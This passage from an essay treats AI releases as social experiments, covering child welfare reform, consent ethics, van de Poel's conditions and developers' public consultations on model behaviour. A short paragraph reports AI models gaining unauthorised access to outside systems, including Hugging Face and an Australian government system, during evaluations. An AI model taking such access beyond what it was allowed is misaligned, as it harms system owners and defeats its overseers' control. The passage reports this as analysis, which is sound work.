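The last practice is performance measurement, which covers both whether people follow the rules and whether the organisation is getting closer to its goals. The measures need revising too, because people learn to game them. Simon writes that after a few American states published death rates for certain kinds of surgery, surgeons reportedly avoided high-risk patients. The states then adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been.

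### Child welfare in Alabama and Utah

American child protection is a detailed public example. By the mid-2000s, courts had found or officials had admitted serious and systematic violations of the law in at least thirty states. Agencies left some children in danger and took others from their parents without first trying to help the family. A foster care manager in Alabama told the Arizona Daily Star that the state used to pick up some children "just because the lights were out".

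At first, courts and lawyers tried to reform these agencies with detailed orders. *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* (Noonan, Sabel and Simon, 2008) describes a 1983 decree in Missouri that set the number of training hours for foster parents, and a 2004 plan in New Jersey with 240 enforceable elements. Both needed fundamental revision. Utah's first settlement, in 1994, required a mental health assessment for every child in care. The requirement was pointless for babies, but changing it took considerable time. Four years after the settlement, Utah had increased its funding and number of caseworkers by more than half, but had made virtually no progress on most of the agreed measures.

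Alabama had settled its own lawsuit in 1992 on different terms, and Utah moved to a similar approach at the end of the decade. Alabama's decree set out principles and left local staff to work out how to apply them. Local offices gained control of money and could buy what a family needed instead of choosing from a central list. Alabama planned to convert about a seventh of its counties each year, beginning with counties that had competed to go first, so that later ones could learn from them. Utah still kept some long checklists. Its 1999 plan contained 112 tasks, according to the National Center for Youth Law's *David C. Lawsuit Transforms Utah’s Child Welfare System*.

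To compare results, both states intensively reviewed a sample of cases. Each year Utah sampled 72 of the roughly 1,500 cases in Salt Lake City and 24 from each of the other four regions. Two reviewers spent about two days on a case, reading the file and interviewing the child, the family and the professionals. They scored the child's situation and the system's performance from one to six, and could not pass a case if the child was unsafe. Some reviewers came from outside the agency.

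In one session, reviewers gave a team high marks for helping a school learn to restrain an autistic boy safely when he became agitated. Another participant noticed that the boy had fewer outbursts at home, even though he spent more time there, and wondered whether the school was too quick to restrain him. Nobody on the team had looked into this, so the group lowered its opinion of the team's work. Through reviews, officials also discovered unsuspected reasons why children placed with relatives did worse than other foster children. Caseworkers had been too keen to choose relatives and had then given them too little training and support. Officials changed the guidelines, and results improved noticeably.

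In Utah's Northern region, the share of reviewed cases in which the system performed acceptably rose from 58% in the 2003 financial year to 96% in 2007. The share of children with acceptable prospects of a permanent home rose from 42% to 88%. However, the overall score for the children's situation was acceptable in every case in both years, so it could not show improvement.

These figures come from only 24 cases a year. The reviewers did not adjust for how difficult the cases were, and their scores are weak evidence of how the children fared later. Noonan and colleagues, who served as reviewers in Utah, call their evidence of better performance "impressionistic". In Alabama, every county had met the target at least once by the time the court ended its supervision in 2007, but some had slipped back. In the county that includes Birmingham, which had a fifth of the state's cases, the system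 performed adequately in only 57% of the cases reviewed. The two states provide better evidence that a public agency can work this way for years and correct itself than that children benefit.

### A frontier developer beside the design

OpenAI and its rivals have versions of all four practices. They revise their safety rules, investigate failures, submit models to audits and run many tests. The table compares a typical frontier developer with the design. The first four rows cover the cycle, and the rest cover the working practices.

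| Element | In the design | At a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The centre, local units and outside stakeholders together | The developer, with advisory input |
| Choosing means | Local units have broad discretion | Customers decide how to use a finished model |
| Comparing results | Units using different means report on common measures | The developer mainly compares its own models and versions |
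| Revising | Goals, measures and procedures | Safeguards, products and release plans; goals if the developer chooses |
| Rewriting rules | Frontline staff can depart from a rule and so start a review | Leaders approve changes to the company's safety rules |
| Root-cause analysis | Staff trace failures through the whole system | Staff trace failures to training, testing or safeguards |
| Peer review | Colleagues from other units, often with outsiders | Internal reviews and audits; outside evaluators apply the developer's risk thresholds |
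| Performance measurement | Progress towards jointly set goals | Tests and usage data, on measures the developer chooses |

Developers match the design most closely in the lower half of the table. In the upper half, customers are the obvious candidates for local units, but like the three towns they can decide only whether and how to use a finished product. People who download a model's weights have far more freedom, since they can retrain it. But the design requires local units to report what happens in return for their discretion, and these people have no duty to do so.

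Iterative deployment also provides weak comparisons. A developer can compare a new model with the last one, or show two versions to two groups of users. This may reveal which version explains fractions better. But a school short of mathematics teachers also needs to know whether paying a retired teacher for two afternoons a week would work better, and the developer has little reason to find out.

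On a more generous reading, the whole industry is the experiment and the developers are its local units, trying different things. OpenAI favours wide access, Anthropic gave one powerful model to cybersecurity defenders before the public, and other companies publish their weights. But this experiment has no centre that can get developers to agree on common measures, make them report and bring outsiders into the choice of goals.

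Sabel and Simon describe a kind of regulation that could supply one. In food safety, a firm writes its own plan for controlling hazards, measures its performance and reports unexpected incidents, including near misses. The regulator checks the plan and the firm's response to incidents, and may eventually make the most successful measures compulsory for every firm. A developer's safety framework looks a lot like such a plan, but in this arrangement the developer is one of the experimenters and the regulator oversees the experiment.

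American states could also act as local units, with the federal government as the centre. OpenAI wants a federal framework that would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois where they cover the same risks. Congress would complete a cycle of experimentation if it first compared how the state laws had worked and then adopted the best parts, but overriding them before anyone had made that comparison would end the experiment early.

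Sabel and Simon warn that adopting the four practices can make organisations more hierarchical. In such organisations, leaders set the goals and measures without input from the front line, and use monitoring more to punish staff than to find out what is going wrong. Only part of this description fits developers, who use much of what they learn from users to improve their models rather than to punish anyone. But the teachers and translators who are among the first to discover what a model does to their work have no formal say in what the developer measures. The company can therefore learn more about them as its monitoring improves without giving them any more influence over its decisions.

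A developer could involve outsiders and still change very little. Congress required states to set up citizen panels to review their child protection agencies, but according to Noonan and colleagues, the panels met erratically and often lacked expertise and access to information.

### Customers as the experimenters

A defender of developers could reply that the experiment already has a vast number of local units, because every customer is one. The economist Friedrich Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure" because nobody knows in advance which products people will want or how best to make them, and rival firms find out by trying. Ralston argues that democratic experimentalism is itself "at least loosely Hayekian", since it also relies on local knowledge and trial and error. His account of Hayek suggests how someone might argue that markets are enough, though he does not claim this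 himself.

No central body could find out what a billion people need from a chatbot. But each of them knows something about their own work and acts on it by subscribing, switching or cancelling. Developers notice what sells and copy it, so this knowledge affects what they make next without users having to attend meetings.

The market has a particular advantage with tacit knowledge, which people cannot put into words. Dorf and Sabel want participants to give explicit reasons, and Ralston thinks they neglect how much people know in other ways. A novelist may feel that a chatbot is making her prose duller without being able to say how, and in a market she can simply stop using it.

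But judgements that people never spell out can also be bad ones. Simon reports that when juvenile justice officials in places including Portland, Oregon, and Santa Cruz, California, replaced some of their informal judgement with standard risk assessments, they locked up fewer young people, and the disproportionate effect on minorities shrank. Among other things, officials had been treating young people from single-parent families as higher risks. Researchers could test such informal criteria only once they had been spelled out, and the ones they tested predicted no better than less discriminatory criteria.

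The market argument also leaves out non-users. A translator who has lost her clients to a chatbot has no subscription to cancel, and her loss may appear in the developer's accounts only as revenue from her former clients. Hayek's view of legislation offers her little help. By Ralston's account, he thought that extensive government intervention also has unintended effects on third parties, so legislators should only codify customary rules. A technology this new has few customary rules to codify. Once a legislature has to step in on behalf of non-users, the experiment includes legislation as well as customers' choices.

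Even customers can choose only from what is on sale. They can leave one developer for another, but they cannot choose a year in which nobody trains a more capable model. In *Experimentalism and Institutional Choice*, the political scientist Jack Knight (2007) observes that in markets generally, people who disagree trade with someone else, and nobody has the job of reviewing the rules under which they all trade. Companies do lobby governments about those rules, but a company that lobbies is taking part in politics, and its customers did not choose its policies by buying its products.

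Competition can also discourage the honest reporting that comparison depends on. Ralston accuses Dorf and Sabel of assuming that local participants will cooperate, and uses the prisoner's dilemma to show why they may not. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to publish embarrassing test results, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| | B publishes | B hides |
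|---|---|---|
| A publishes | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| A hides | A: 1, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A does better by hiding whatever B does, because it gets its first choice instead of its second if B publishes, and its third instead of its fourth if B hides. The same holds for B, so both hide and end up with their third choice, although both would have preferred that they both publish. Real developers may have other reasons to be open, such as wanting customers' trust, and they deal with each other repeatedly. But Ralston points out that repetition does not guarantee cooperation, and that participants may need rewards for cooperating or penalties for refusing. Sabel and Simon give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. They think it worked mainly because countries learned from each other, with trade sanctions as a background threat, particularly for countries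 that failed to report accurately.

### Conditions for a fair experiment

In his essay, Knight also raises a more basic objection, which he developed with Jim Johnson. He was responding to the economist Dani Rodrik, who wanted countries to find out by experiment which institutions would help their economies grow. Knight agrees with the aim but points out that experimentation is itself an institution and works only under the right conditions. Somebody has to check that those conditions hold, but whoever checks also needs the right conditions, which somebody else must check, and so on without end.

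Knight and Johnson think democratic decision-making can stop this regress, because citizens who argue about a policy can also argue about how they are making the decision. A parliament, for instance, can debate its own election rules. But Knight says this works only under conditions of "freedom and equality", and he claims only that democracy is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. On this view, a developer cannot make its releases democratic just by responding well to public reactions. If the company alone has decided what to try, how to judge the results and how people may respond, the public has had no fair influence over the arrangement.

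The objection is also a problem for democratic experimentalism. When stakeholders meet, a developer can send lawyers and engineers, while translators may have no organisation to represent them. Sabel and Simon admit that unequal resources will affect what the participants agree on. They suggest neutral moderators, money for weaker groups and a ban on certain outcomes, such as explicit racial discrimination. They also suggest changing what happens if the participants fail to agree.

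Their example is the US Endangered Species Act. Before the law, a builder could go ahead without listening to anyone. The law forbids building that would damage the habitat of a listed species, but it makes an exception if officials commit to an adequate plan for limiting the harm. A key test of the plan is whether stakeholders approve it. Sabel and Simon call the ban a penalty default. Lawmakers can use it to give the builder a reason to negotiate, even if they don't think a ban is the best outcome.

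Unless a law prevents it, an AI developer may release a model while those who object are still trying to organise. Reversing this default would give objectors bargaining power, but some might hold up a useful product to win private concessions, a risk that Simon acknowledges in any procedure that gives everyone a veto. The reversed default would be easier to defend for a few very consequential decisions than for every chatbot update. Even then, Sabel and Simon concede, it would rarely be possible to tell how much inequality had affected the result.

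But if reformers had to wait until everyone had equal influence, Alabama's child welfare reform could never have begun. Families had very little power over the agency that had taken their children. They did have lawyers and a federal court that could make the agency change and open its cases to an outside monitor. Parents and older children gained a regular part in planning their own cases only after that.

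## Whether people have agreed to be part of the experiment

A town that votes to try a lower speed limit for a year is experimenting on itself, because the residents or their elected representatives chose the limit and can drop it. A car company that tests driverless cars on the same streets without asking is experimenting on the town, even if its test is safer and better run. Many cases fall in between, such as Alabama's child welfare reform, which a public court supervised but families did not design.

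Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, places AI at the car company's end of the range. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, she calls generative AI an experiment "being conducted upon us". Bioethicists wrote the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979 in response to Nazi experiments and to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed men with syphilis for four decades. Software companies faced no similar checks as they adopted "continual beta", the habit of releasing unfinished products and watching people use them. Taylor adds that much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, although they are the subjects of the experiment.

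Her statement that generative AI has no formal mechanism for considering potential harms is too strong for 2026, since developers test models before release and California requires them to publish safety frameworks. But developers still approve their own releases, whereas a hospital needs an ethics committee's approval to try a new drug.

The difference in ethical review between universities and companies is hard to defend in principle. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) notes that a scientist needs an ethics board's permission to interview people, while a journalist does not. Companies can likewise run tests on millions of users without the review a university would need for the same test. Mollen finds no meaningful difference between the activities to justify this, and warns that researchers can escape review by working with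 a company. He wants similar ethical demands on universities and companies. Universities arguably review too much, and no sensible board would want to approve every change to the colour of a button, which is a reason to match the review to the risk.

However, even strict medical rules would leave a gap. They mainly protect people who take part in a study, rather than others affected by it, such as a translator who loses her clients to a chatbot.

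### Why individual consent fails

In a 1983 textbook on engineering ethics, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the test of whether it is acceptable. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts their description but rejects informed consent as the test.

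He calls a technology experimental if people cannot yet judge its social benefits and risks from experience of operating it. Google's computerised glasses were experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but nobody has much experience of storing waste for ten thousand years. Similarly, after a few years of chatbots, schools know a good deal about how they affect homework but very little about how growing up with them affects people as adults.

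Asking everyone for consent is impractical because nobody can identify all the people a new technology will affect. It might also be undesirable, since any one person could veto the technology however much the others stood to gain. If each of 10,000 townspeople were 99.9% likely to agree to something, independently of the rest, the chance that they all agreed would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

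Medicine can usually avoid this problem because patients mostly bear the risks individually. One patient can refuse a drug while another takes it. Van de Poel points out that technological risks can be collective, like that of a nuclear meltdown. Chatbots carry both individual and collective risks. People can choose not to confide in a chatbot, but they can't opt out of the risk that fraudsters will use one. In *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, first published by TDWI, Green (2023) observes that nobody asks bystanders for written consent to the risk of being hit by a self-driving car. He also notes that the licence people accept when they download an app protects its developer, not them.

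Consent must also be informed. In a drug trial, researchers usually know the possible effects, even if they don't know how likely each one is. With an experimental technology, some effects are unknown to everyone, so no consent form could list them. Developers can hardly deny this, because their own case for iterative deployment starts from the same premise.

Martin and Schinzinger had a fallback for when nobody can identify the individuals. Someone would publish the information a rational person would need, and a group with similar interests and exposure to the risk would consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that the information may not exist, and that Martin and Schinzinger do not say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member could again veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent, though he thinks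 it may be justified in another way.

### Consent without full knowledge

One reply is that consent never required full knowledge. In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), the philosopher Etye Steinberg notes that some AI systems can change how they work over time, so people who accept the terms of service cannot know what they are agreeing to. He calls this radical ignorance and points out that it also exists in other settings where consent seems perfectly good. He argues that consent can be valid without being fully informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy.

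Medical research suggests what such institutions would have to do. The codes that van de Poel examined require more than the patient's signature. A committee reviews the plan before anyone signs, and researchers must monitor the risks and be prepared to stop. Patients can leave when they like, and they are entitled to treatment and compensation if the trial harms them. Under the Helsinki Declaration, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, physicians remain responsible for their patients' health even after the patients consent. A patient can reasonably agree to a trial she only partly understands because other people still have duties to her after she consents.

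Suppose a woman signs up for a chatbot to practise her Spanish. Six months later, after several updates, it remembers what she has told it about her marriage and offers to answer her email. Her original click is poor evidence that she agreed to this. It would be stronger evidence if a body independent of the developer had decided which changes require fresh permission, watched for harm and told users what it found. She would also need to be able to leave without losing her work, and to get a remedy if something went wrong. Leaving is harder than it sounds, and *Can AI Be Consentful?*, an essay published on the AI platform Hugging Face, lists consent that people cannot meaningfully withdraw among the basic problems that AI creates.

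This approach could make the agreement between a user and a developer much more meaningful. It does nothing for the translator, whom nobody asked for consent, because institutions can only improve consent that someone has already given. For people outside the transaction, the decision has to be collective.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel worked out what a collective decision would require by going back to the principles behind medical consent. He read the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule (the American regulations on research with human subjects) and matched almost every article to one or more of four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respect for autonomy, and justice. He then rewrote the requirements to fit technologies where nobody can list the subjects or fully know the risks.

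The first seven of the resulting sixteen conditions concern avoiding harm. Those who introduce a technology should exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about it, monitor its effects, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should also contain the risks, scale up deliberately, and avoid locking society into the technology or undermining society's resilience. The eighth condition is a reasonable expectation of social benefit. Van de Poel left out the medical requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can calculate that balance while the risks are unknown. The ninth is a clear division of responsibilities, since a social experiment has no single experimenter.

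Conditions 10 to 13 take the place of individual consent. The subjects must be informed, and "democratically legitimized bodies" must approve the experiment. But a majority might approve something that ruins a minority, so the subjects must also be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. The last three conditions, on justice, offer further protection by covering vulnerable people, the fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and the reversal of harm or compensation for it.

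Van de Poel considers each condition binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he warns against using the list as a checklist. A developer that fails one condition has not necessarily acted wrongly, but it needs such a reason.

### The conditions applied to a chatbot release

Suppose a developer tests a new version of a general chatbot, then releases it to anyone with an internet connection while keeping the weights on its own computers. The developer can reasonably expect social benefits, monitors use and can withdraw the model, so it meets several of the early conditions at least in part.

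Van de Poel takes his condition about scaling up from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to try changes in a limited part of society first. Iterative deployment makes models more capable in steps, but each step can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Anthropic came closer to what Popper had in mind when it decided to give a powerful model to cybersecurity defenders before the public.

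The table covers the conditions on responsibility, consent and justice. The subjects of the experiment include non-users whom the release affects.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Unclear | The developer is responsible for the model, but nobody in particular is responsible for tracking its effects on schools or jobs |
| 10. Subjects are informed | Partly met | Users can read about the model; many non-users never learn that it affects them |
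| 11. Democratically legitimised bodies approve | Unmet in the United States | The company's own leaders approve the release |
| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Mostly unmet | Users can send feedback, but only the developer can change or stop the release |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Partly met | Users can stop; a teacher cannot stop receiving essays that a chatbot wrote |
| 14. Protection of vulnerable people | Unclear | Safeguards for children and people in distress vary between companies |
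| 15. Fair distribution | Unclear | Nobody has to establish who gains and who loses |
| 16. Harm is reversible or compensated | Mostly unmet | Courts may help some victims; a translator who has lost her clients probably has no claim |

A defender of the developer could dispute the conclusion about public approval by pointing out that legislatures know about chatbots and leave them legal, and that people in a free society do not normally need permission to offer something new. California's legislature has considered frontier AI in particular, and chose to require safety frameworks and incident reports instead of a licence. That choice gives releases some democratic authority, but it only governs what developers must disclose and leaves them to judge whether a particular model is worth the risk. One state's legislature also cannot approve a release for people outside the state.

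The results depend on who counts as a subject. If only users count, the developer does fairly well at informing them and letting them withdraw, and a better feedback process would help give them influence. Most of the failures concern people who never signed up, and the law may not help them much. In *Responsible management of social experiments*, Zoë Robaey and Arno Simons compared existing policies for introducing uncertain technologies with six values behind responsible experimentation, and found that the policies lacked justice.

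### Peterson's objection

The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that calling technologies social experiments achieves nothing. In *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel summarises the objection as being that the label replaces one question with another. Instead of asking whether a technology is ethically acceptable, we ask whether it is "an ethically acceptable social experiment", as Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* puts it. If we can't answer the first question, it's not obvious why asking the second should help. Peterson returned to the dispute in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), where he criticised three possible reasons for adopting the idea.

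His point is easy to see in the sixteen conditions. It would be wrong to make translators bear all the burdens of a technology, or to expose children to harm, whether or not anyone called it an experiment. These conditions are ordinary ethics, and van de Poel himself took them from principles that are not specific to technology.

Peter Kroes, in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, objects to the word "experiment" for a different reason. He argues that introducing a technology into society is not an experiment in the sense used in the natural and social sciences, and he emphasises the difficulty of control. This objection matters less for van de Poel, who means trial and error rather than testing hypotheses under controlled conditions. Dewey used "experimental" in a similarly broad way. Still, Kroes's point is a useful warning against giving a release the authority of science by calling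 it an experiment.

One answer to Peterson is that the introduction of a technology is an ongoing experiment and not a one-off decision. This is the view in 4TU.Federation's *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, which describes a research project on the idea. A release that was acceptable in January may be unacceptable in June because of what people have learned since, or because the developer has stopped monitoring it. Ordinary ethical assessment can also be repeated, as Peterson could reply, but in practice assessors often stop once a product is on sale. From 1972 to 1995, the United States formally assessed new technologies before their introduction.

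The idea has also led to practical proposals. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), co-written by van de Poel, turns the sixteen conditions into four procedures for trying AI in schools. The work starts with exploring the likely impact, then moves to small tests in controlled settings and finally to field experiments. The demands depend on the degree of automation, measured on a six-level scale. The gradual sequence is advisable when a teacher keeps control, but would be compulsory from the fourth level, where the teacher at times hands oversight to the machine. If a study found signs that a school was becoming dependent on the technology, the ethics committee might have to refer the decision to a public committee. The procedures are specific enough for a school to follow, but Oxford University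 Press notes that no institution has formally tested the wider approach.

Peterson is probably right that the label "experiment" adds nothing to the question of whether harm is wrong. His case against applying it to iterative deployment is weaker, because AI developers, unlike toaster manufacturers, justify releases partly by what they will learn from them. A company that releases a model to discover its effects has chosen to be an experimenter, and people can reasonably ask it to accept the duties that go with that role.

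### Who accepts the harm

*Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on an October 2026 Politico interview in which Altman explained how OpenAI's view of regulation differs from Anthropic's. He said the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" and for people's agency. He would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. But he excluded catastrophic risks, saying people should accept only "bounded risks" that "we understand".

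Much of this is reasonable. A society that tolerated no scams would have to give up the telephone. Altman can also appeal to autonomy, since shutting people out of a powerful technology takes choices away from them too. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman called the idea of one lab holding AI and sharing out the gains "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

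But in the interview Altman is only saying what the world ought to accept. Someone still has to accept it on behalf of the people who will be harmed, who are often not the people who benefit. Suppose a chatbot saves a million people $100 a year each and costs a thousand translators $20,000 a year each. The gains are $100 million a year, five times the $20 million in losses, but the translators are still much worse off. The winners could compensate them with a fifth of the gains, but are not obliged to. Altman expects a far better ratio than five to one, but even then the losses could fall on people who don't share in the gains.

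Altman's limit to understood risks also fits awkwardly with the case for iterative deployment. A developer that already understands a model's risks has less need of a public release to discover them, and one that doesn't would fail his test by releasing it. He could answer that a risk can be limited without being known in detail, as when a bank caps each transfer without knowing which customers will fall for a fraud. That is a good answer where someone has set a cap and checked that it works, but it is less convincing after a summer in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Australian government system without authorisation.

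Anthropic found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. The testing put the owners of those systems at risk without giving them any new access to AI. Altman's argument for accepting some harm in return for wide access cannot justify that kind of risk.

Democracies impose comparable risks without asking each person. A parliament may raise a speed limit knowing that more pedestrians will die, and governments license power stations near people who voted against them. Such decisions can be legitimate if a body with authority over the risk, answerable to the people who face it, makes them in public under rules it can later change. Those who lose can campaign, go to court and vote the government out. So the lack of individual consent is not a decisive objection to releasing AI.

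OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an agreement on voluntary industry standards at the White House a few days before the interview was published. Congress had not passed a law on AI. Voluntary standards may well reduce harm, but they don't require any official to hear objections to a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could require tests and audits and block or reverse a release. Anthropic says its proposed rules would cover only frontier models, so most products would need no approval.

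Aviation, like AI deployment, affects bystanders as well as the people who choose to use it. The same regulator is responsible for the safety of passengers and of people under the flight path. It never asks the people on the ground to consent to a particular aircraft, but they can ask their representatives to change its rules, and an airline cannot overrule the regulator by showing that its passengers are satisfied.

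## Who decides what is tried

Framing an experiment means choosing the problem, the options, the measure of success and the conditions for stopping. The council that tried a chatbot in its school for one term made these choices itself before the trial began. It chose to address a shortage of mathematics teachers, picked the chatbot as the option to try, and set some measures of success and a date for stopping. An aviation regulator, by contrast, approves an aircraft after somebody else has decided what to build. People who make none of these choices can still give useful opinions on an experiment, but others have framed it.

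A frontier model involves at least five decisions that someone has to frame: whether to build it, whether to release it, how soon to follow it with the next one, who gets access, and how it behaves by default. Each decision has all four parts, which makes at least twenty choices. Whether to build, for instance, depends on what the model is for, what else could serve that purpose, what would count as success, and what finding would end the project. Some choices matter more than others, and some nearly settle others. For example, a company that has spent a fortune on training a model has already largely committed itself to releasing it.

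### What developers have asked the public

Since 2023, developers have consulted the public about AI several times, nearly always about its default behaviour. OpenAI's 2023 programme "Democratic inputs to AI" paid 10 outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of consulting the public. According to OpenAI, the teams produced tools for video deliberation, platforms for crowds to audit AI models, mathematical guarantees of representation, and methods for turning people's beliefs into a form engineers could use to fine-tune a model. Each team set its own task, so the teams did not all put the same question to the same group of people.

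*Collective Alignment*, an OpenAI event announcement, reports that the programme's teams struggled to recruit people across the digital divide and to produce a coherent result from diverse views. OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels quotes Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, as saying that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

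In the same year Anthropic, which trains its models on a written set of principles called a "constitution", worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to let members of the public write one. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, answered the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They could vote on existing rules or add their own. Researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and compared them (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Landemore notes that the public's version was less biased in some areas.

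Participants had a part in framing because they could add rules that Anthropic had not thought of. But Anthropic had already decided that there would be a chatbot and that it needed rules, so a participant who thought the company should not be building it had no rule to propose. The effect on products was also small. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly reworded the principles for a research model, and used one of the clauses to train a deployed model.

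OpenAI's largest published exercise on the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, followed two years later. The premise of *Collective alignment* (2025) is that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and required all of them to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

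OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it looks, because the participants never read the document and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

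Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. The reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also admits that people judged each case in isolation, without weighing, say, a more permissive rule on erotica against the safety of children. That is a good reason for a company not to adopt the rankings wholesale, but a different design could have let participants weigh the trade-off themselves.

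The follow-up in January 2026 was a research tool, the *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It pairs contested prompts with the criteria behind people's preferences, so researchers can see which answers a crowd liked and why. Scores based on these criteria predicted how people ranked answers outside the original sample.

| Exercise | Participants | Task | Decision covered | Force | Result |
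|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, with participants of their own | Invent ways to collect public input | None directly | Advisory | Prototypes and a new team at OpenAI |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | Vote on a chatbot's rules or add some | Default behaviour | Advisory | A research model; one clause for a deployed model |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank answers to OpenAI's prompts | Default behaviour | Advisory | Changes to the Model Spec that OpenAI selected |
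| CoVal, 2026 | A crowd of raters | Give the reasons behind their preferences | Default behaviour | Advisory | A public dataset and a scoring method |

None of the four exercises let the public decide whether to build or release a model, how fast to move or whom to admit. Out of twenty choices, participants had a part in perhaps two, by suggesting options for default behaviour and criteria for a good answer. This influence is still worth having, because defaults reach everyone who never changes the settings, and a small change to how a chatbot answers a frightened person may affect many conversations.

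Consulting more people would not by itself let the public make more of the decisions. Landemore points out that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries and within one week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Asking about hopes comes closer to framing than asking people to rank answers does, because hopes bear on what problem AI should solve. But Anthropic interviewed only its users, and it kept the power to decide what to do with their hopes.

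### Who wrote the October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec revision it published on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, companies that build on its models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and those companies.

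According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send feedback forms, publish criticism or take part in exercises like the one in 2025. OpenAI says many changes since the first version have come from public feedback. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the October revision, the company asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. The new version was already in force as the company's target by then.

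The revision organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This makes the choice of who sets the values more important, because the values will settle cases for which nobody has written a rule. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that few people would object to any of the five values but that they often conflict, so the substance lies in the trade-offs.

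Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, compared the old and new versions line by line. He found that OpenAI now lets users override the rules on controlling side effects, which previously nobody outside the company could override. He also objected to cuts to the sections on loving humanity and being curious, which the company had treated as guidance on style. He could do this because OpenAI publishes the document. This is an advantage over companies that keep their rules private, because readers can tell faults from intended behaviour and see when the policy changes. But his objections, like those in any other blog post, don't bind OpenAI, which may be persuaded by them or may not reply.

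Outsiders also have the least influence over the strictest rules. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy. This has a safety rationale, because the highest rules include those against helping to cause a catastrophe, and a thousand people's rankings of sample answers would be a poor reason to loosen them. But users who disagree with these rules cannot switch them off.

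Iterative deployment is one of the Model Spec's premises. In March OpenAI listed three goals from the Spec's preamble, and the first was to "iteratively deploy models that empower developers and users". Comments on the Spec are therefore about how a model should behave once OpenAI has released it.

Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that would also make a good rule for consultations. A model may help users reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI was making such a prediction when it inferred new rules from people's rankings without checking those rules with them. It said so openly and described the exercise as an early experiment, but a reader could easily take "public input" to mean that the public had approved the result.

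### How much power a consultation transfers

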